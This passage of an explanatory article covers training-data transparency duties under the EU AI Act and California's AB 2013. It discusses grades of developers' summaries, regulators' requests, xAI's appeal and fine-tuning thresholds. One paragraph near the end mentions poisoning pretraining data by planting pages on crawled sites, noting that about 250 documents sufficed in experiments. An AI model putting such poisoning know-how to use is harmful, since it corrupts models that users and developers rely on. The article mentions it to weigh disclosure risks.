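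In March, *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (2026), by the same researchers, suggested that the large companies were taking advantage of the gap between the duty taking effect and 2 August, when the Commission could start enforcing it. The dates of later summaries fit that explanation. xAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (2026) is dated 8 July, and OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026) and *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.2* (2026) are dated 29 and 30 July respectively.

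By 7 August the lab had found 39 summaries. By early December, according to AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency*, a running list, it had found 80 and graded 64 of them. The March finding is therefore out of date. All six leading developers have now published at least one summary, though mostly with mediocre grades:

| Model | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Apertus (Swiss AI Initiative) | A | A+ |
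| Nemotron 3 and 3.5 (Nvidia) | B | C+ |
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | C+ | C |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | C+ | D+ |
| Grok 4.5 (xAI) | C | C |
| Mistral Large 3 (Mistral) | C | C |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | C | D+ |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | C | D+ |
| DeepSeek-V4 (DeepSeek) | D+ | D+ |

The lab was still grading the summary for Anthropic's newer Claude Opus 5.5. It also listed 46 models that, according to its preliminary analysis, need a summary but for which it could find none. They include 14 from Google, six from Anthropic and four from OpenAI, including two versions of GPT-5.6. Another model's summary may cover some of these. Neither list includes Gemini 4 Argon, Google's latest frontier model, or Alibaba's Qwen models, which many companies use as a base.

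These grades measure how well a company filled in the form. The graders can't see the training data, so a false summary with specific, consistent answers could get an A. The form is also easier for some developers. Bria AI trains only on licensed data, so it has much less to disclose than a company that crawls the web. In the January assessment, one researcher scored each summary and the other reviewed the scores, which is a weaker check than two people scoring independently.

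### What the EU has done about it

In late August, soon after it gained the power to do so, the Commission's AI Office sent requests for information to more than 30 companies that had neither published a summary nor taken part in informal talks, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. The companies must explain how they comply with copyright rules and supply the missing summaries. A company that ignores a request or gives a misleading answer risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover.

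Mondaq dates the requests to 29 August. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, dates them to 24 August and says they were titled "Simple request for information". His firm represents model providers before the regulator, and he describes the regulator's approach until then as very cooperative. Neither account reports a fine.

The requests went to companies that had published no summary. Companies that published a vague one are harder cases, because the AI Office would have to decide how much detail is "sufficient". That decision may not come soon, since in November the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

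### California and xAI's appeal

AB 2013 contains no penalties of its own. Popular AI reports that a legislative committee expected the state to enforce it through California's general law on unfair competition, and that the state's Justice Department asked for money to do so.

The first disclosures, from OpenAI and Anthropic, stayed close to the statute's phrase "high-level summary" and named no specific datasets, according to PYMNTS's *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute* (2026). In *Why is Anthropic's training data disclosure AI-generated?*, Johnston suspects that Claude wrote Anthropic's disclosure because it has the headings and bold labels typical of a chatbot. Formatting is weak evidence of authorship, and knowing who wrote the disclosure wouldn't tell us whether it was accurate.

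xAI sued on 29 December 2025, three days before the law took effect. It argues that California is forcing it to speak, in breach of the First Amendment, that the law is too vague, and that making it reveal trade secrets amounts to taking its property without compensation. California replies that the summaries are factual statements about a product, which a state may require more easily than other kinds of speech.

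On 4 March 2026 a federal district judge, Jesus Bernal, refused to suspend the law while the case continues. He accepted that training data could in theory be a trade secret, but found that xAI hadn't shown its datasets or methods were especially sensitive compared with its competitors', according to Tech Newsday's *Judge rejects xAI bid to block California AI training data transparency law*.

xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, which heard the case on 18 November. The judges seemed sceptical of xAI's position and cited their court's recent decisions upholding disclosure laws on drug prices and climate change, as Atkins (2026), in *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*, reports. California's lawyer also faced a difficult question. Judge Danielle Forrest asked him where the state's power to demand information ends.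 The court had published no decision by 28 November, and developers still have to comply in the meantime.

The court is deciding only whether to block enforcement against xAI for now. If xAI loses, it can keep arguing in the district court that the law is unconstitutional. If it wins, it will still be subject to the EU duty, under which it has already published summaries. Those summaries make it harder for xAI to argue that any general description of its sources would damage its business, though they don't settle what an American state may compel a company to say.

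### Developers that publish more

The Swiss AI Initiative got its high grades with the same form that OpenAI and Anthropic used. It filled in every field for four Apertus models, writing "not applicable" where a question didn't apply. Blankvoort and colleagues recommend it as an example for others. Its later summary, for Apertus 1.5, received a lower transparency grade, a B+.

Ai2, a non-profit research institute, releases the training data of its OLMo models, not just a summary. The journalist could search this data for her article without asking anyone. OLMoTrace, which matches a model's replies with its training text, depends on this kind of access. Gensyn goes further with OPEN-1B, whose training outsiders can in principle replay.

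IBM signs the weights of its Granite models, but AI Accountability Lab has found no EU training-data summary for four Granite models.

IBM evidently makes much of its information available outside the EU form. Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores developers on 100 questions about their data, models and use, gave IBM 95 points in December 2025 and xAI 14. Stanford CRFM's *xAI Transparency Report* shows that xAI got a point for naming its crawler and explaining how to opt out, but none for the main sources of user data in its training. The Index found that training data remained one of the least transparent subjects across all the developers.

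An owner choosing a base model has to look at the signature, the summary and the data separately, because a supplier that does well on one may provide nothing for another.

### When the insurer has to publish a summary

A company that fine-tunes someone else's model can come under these rules too. In the EU, this depends mainly on how much computing the fine-tuning takes. Under guidelines the Commission issued in July 2025, a company becomes the provider of a modified model if the modification takes more than a third of the computing that went into the original. The company's summary then needs to cover only the data it added.

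The insurer is far below that limit. Training the base model took about 7 × 10²³ operations, so the limit is a third of that, or 2.4 × 10²³. The insurer's continued pretraining took 3 × 10²⁰, about 800 times less than the limit. To become a provider, it would have to train on some 5 trillion tokens instead of 6 billion. One of Cursor's vice presidents said that only a quarter of the computing behind Composer 2 came from its base model. If so, Cursor's own training took three times as much computing as the base model, which is far over the limit.

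If a company can't find out or estimate the original figure, the guidelines offer a substitute. For an ordinary general-purpose model, it is a third of 10²³ operations, the level above which the Commission generally treats a language model as general-purpose. The insurer's run comes to about 1% of that. If the insurer trained an 8-billion-parameter model from scratch, it would pass the full 10²³ after about 2 trillion tokens.

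Internal use can also be exempt. According to the AI Act's introductory text, the duties shouldn't apply to a company's own model if it is used only for internal processes, isn't essential to a product or service for others, and doesn't affect people's rights. A model that sorts the insurer's meeting notes would probably qualify, but one that helps decide claims probably wouldn't, even if only employees see its output.

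The insurer is exempt from the summary because it is below the computing limit, but other requirements still apply. For example, since 2 August 2026 chatbots have had to tell users in the EU that they are automated systems, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

California's AB 2013 instead covers anyone who substantially modifies a generative AI system for public use, and fine-tuning counts if it materially changes what the system does or how well it does it. Popular AI notes that the law has no minimum company size and no general exemption for open-weight models. If the insurer offers its chatbot to customers in California, it probably has to publish a summary, even though it has added only 0.04% to the model's training text. The law probably wouldn't cover a tool for the insurer's own employees, because the public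 can't use it.

The insurer could answer the 12 questions for its own data from its manifest. For the base model, it could only cite what the supplier has published. In the EU it has some leverage, because a business that builds a general-purpose model into its own system may complain to the AI Office about a supplier that doesn't provide the required documentation. According to Mondaq, a well-supported complaint can lead to an inquiry. The insurer's dated entry "Asked on 3 March, no reply" would be useful evidence.

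### Why developers withhold the details

Developers' main argument against disclosure is that their data is a trade secret. xAI told the Ninth Circuit that even a partial account of its sources could show rivals what to collect. This is plausible for some data. If a company paid specialists to write 50,000 worked examples of tax advice, a competitor that learned of them could commission its own.

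The argument is much weaker for ordinary web text. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* calls it an open secret that developers all pretrain on essentially the same public data. If so, competitors would learn little from a list of crawled websites. The valuable secrets would be the private data, the filters and the proportions of each source. Neither law requires a company to publish its filtering code or an exact recipe.

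Lawsuits probably explain more of developers' silence about web text. Orr (2026), in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*, writes that copyright cases have given developers a reason to be opaque. Reddit, for example, sued Anthropic in 2025 for allegedly collecting users' comments to train Claude. If Anthropic had listed Reddit among the sites it crawled, Reddit could have used the list as evidence. AI Accountability Lab found that none of the data sources in current lawsuits over AI training appeared in the summaries it had read by August.

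This caution makes sense for the company, but the EU requires the summaries partly so that authors can enforce their rights. A summary that omits whatever an author might sue over defeats that purpose. The European Federation of Journalists, which had called for more detailed duties, argues in *European Commission caves in to Big Tech to the detriment of authors* that the template itself is too weak to help authors do this. Some critics also have a direct interest. The Center for Investigative Reporting, which filed a brief in support of California's law, is suing OpenAI over the use of its articles, as Mother Jones' *Center for Investigative Reporting Files Brief in xAI's Lawsuit* acknowledges.

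Disclosure can also create a security risk. An attacker who knows exactly which sites a company crawls, and when, can plant poisoned pages there, and about 250 documents were enough in the experiments on pretraining. Publishing the list after training would avoid much of this risk because it would be too late to poison that run, though the list could still help an attacker poison the next one if the company goes back to the same sites. But even without a list, an attacker can guess that a large public website will be in the data.

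Critics also point out that small developers manage to fill in the form. Blankvoort and colleagues argue that well-funded laboratories should be able to do what small teams of researchers have done. This is a good reply to any complaint about the workload but not to the point about lawsuits, because a developer that uses only open or licensed text risks much less by naming it.

Orr doubts that longer lists would help much. A list of contents shows what is in a dataset but not why somebody put it there, who decided, or what they rejected. For example, outsiders don't know how OpenAI's or Anthropic's crawler chooses which pages to visit first. Research Orr cites found that these choices can favour older, well-linked, English-language sites run by institutions. Orr adds that companies tend to write their documentation afterwards, as a tidy sequence of steps, so readers never learn that anyone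 could have decided differently.

This criticism applies to the insurer too. Suppose one of its filters removes letters with many spelling mistakes. The log records how many letters were removed, which ones, and under which rule. It doesn't record that the engineer considered a looser rule, or whether anyone noticed that most of the removed letters came from customers writing in their second language. The chatbot may then serve those customers worse, and even with a perfect manifest, an auditor would have to work out why independently.

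The insurer can close part of this gap with little extra work. When the engineer sets a filter, she can briefly note its purpose, the alternatives she tried and who might lose out, then sign the notes along with the processing log. A frontier developer would be more reluctant to publish such notes than a list of websites, because the notes describe the filtering choices that competitors would most like to copy. It could still show them in confidence to a regulator or an auditor, if its engineers wrote them at the time.
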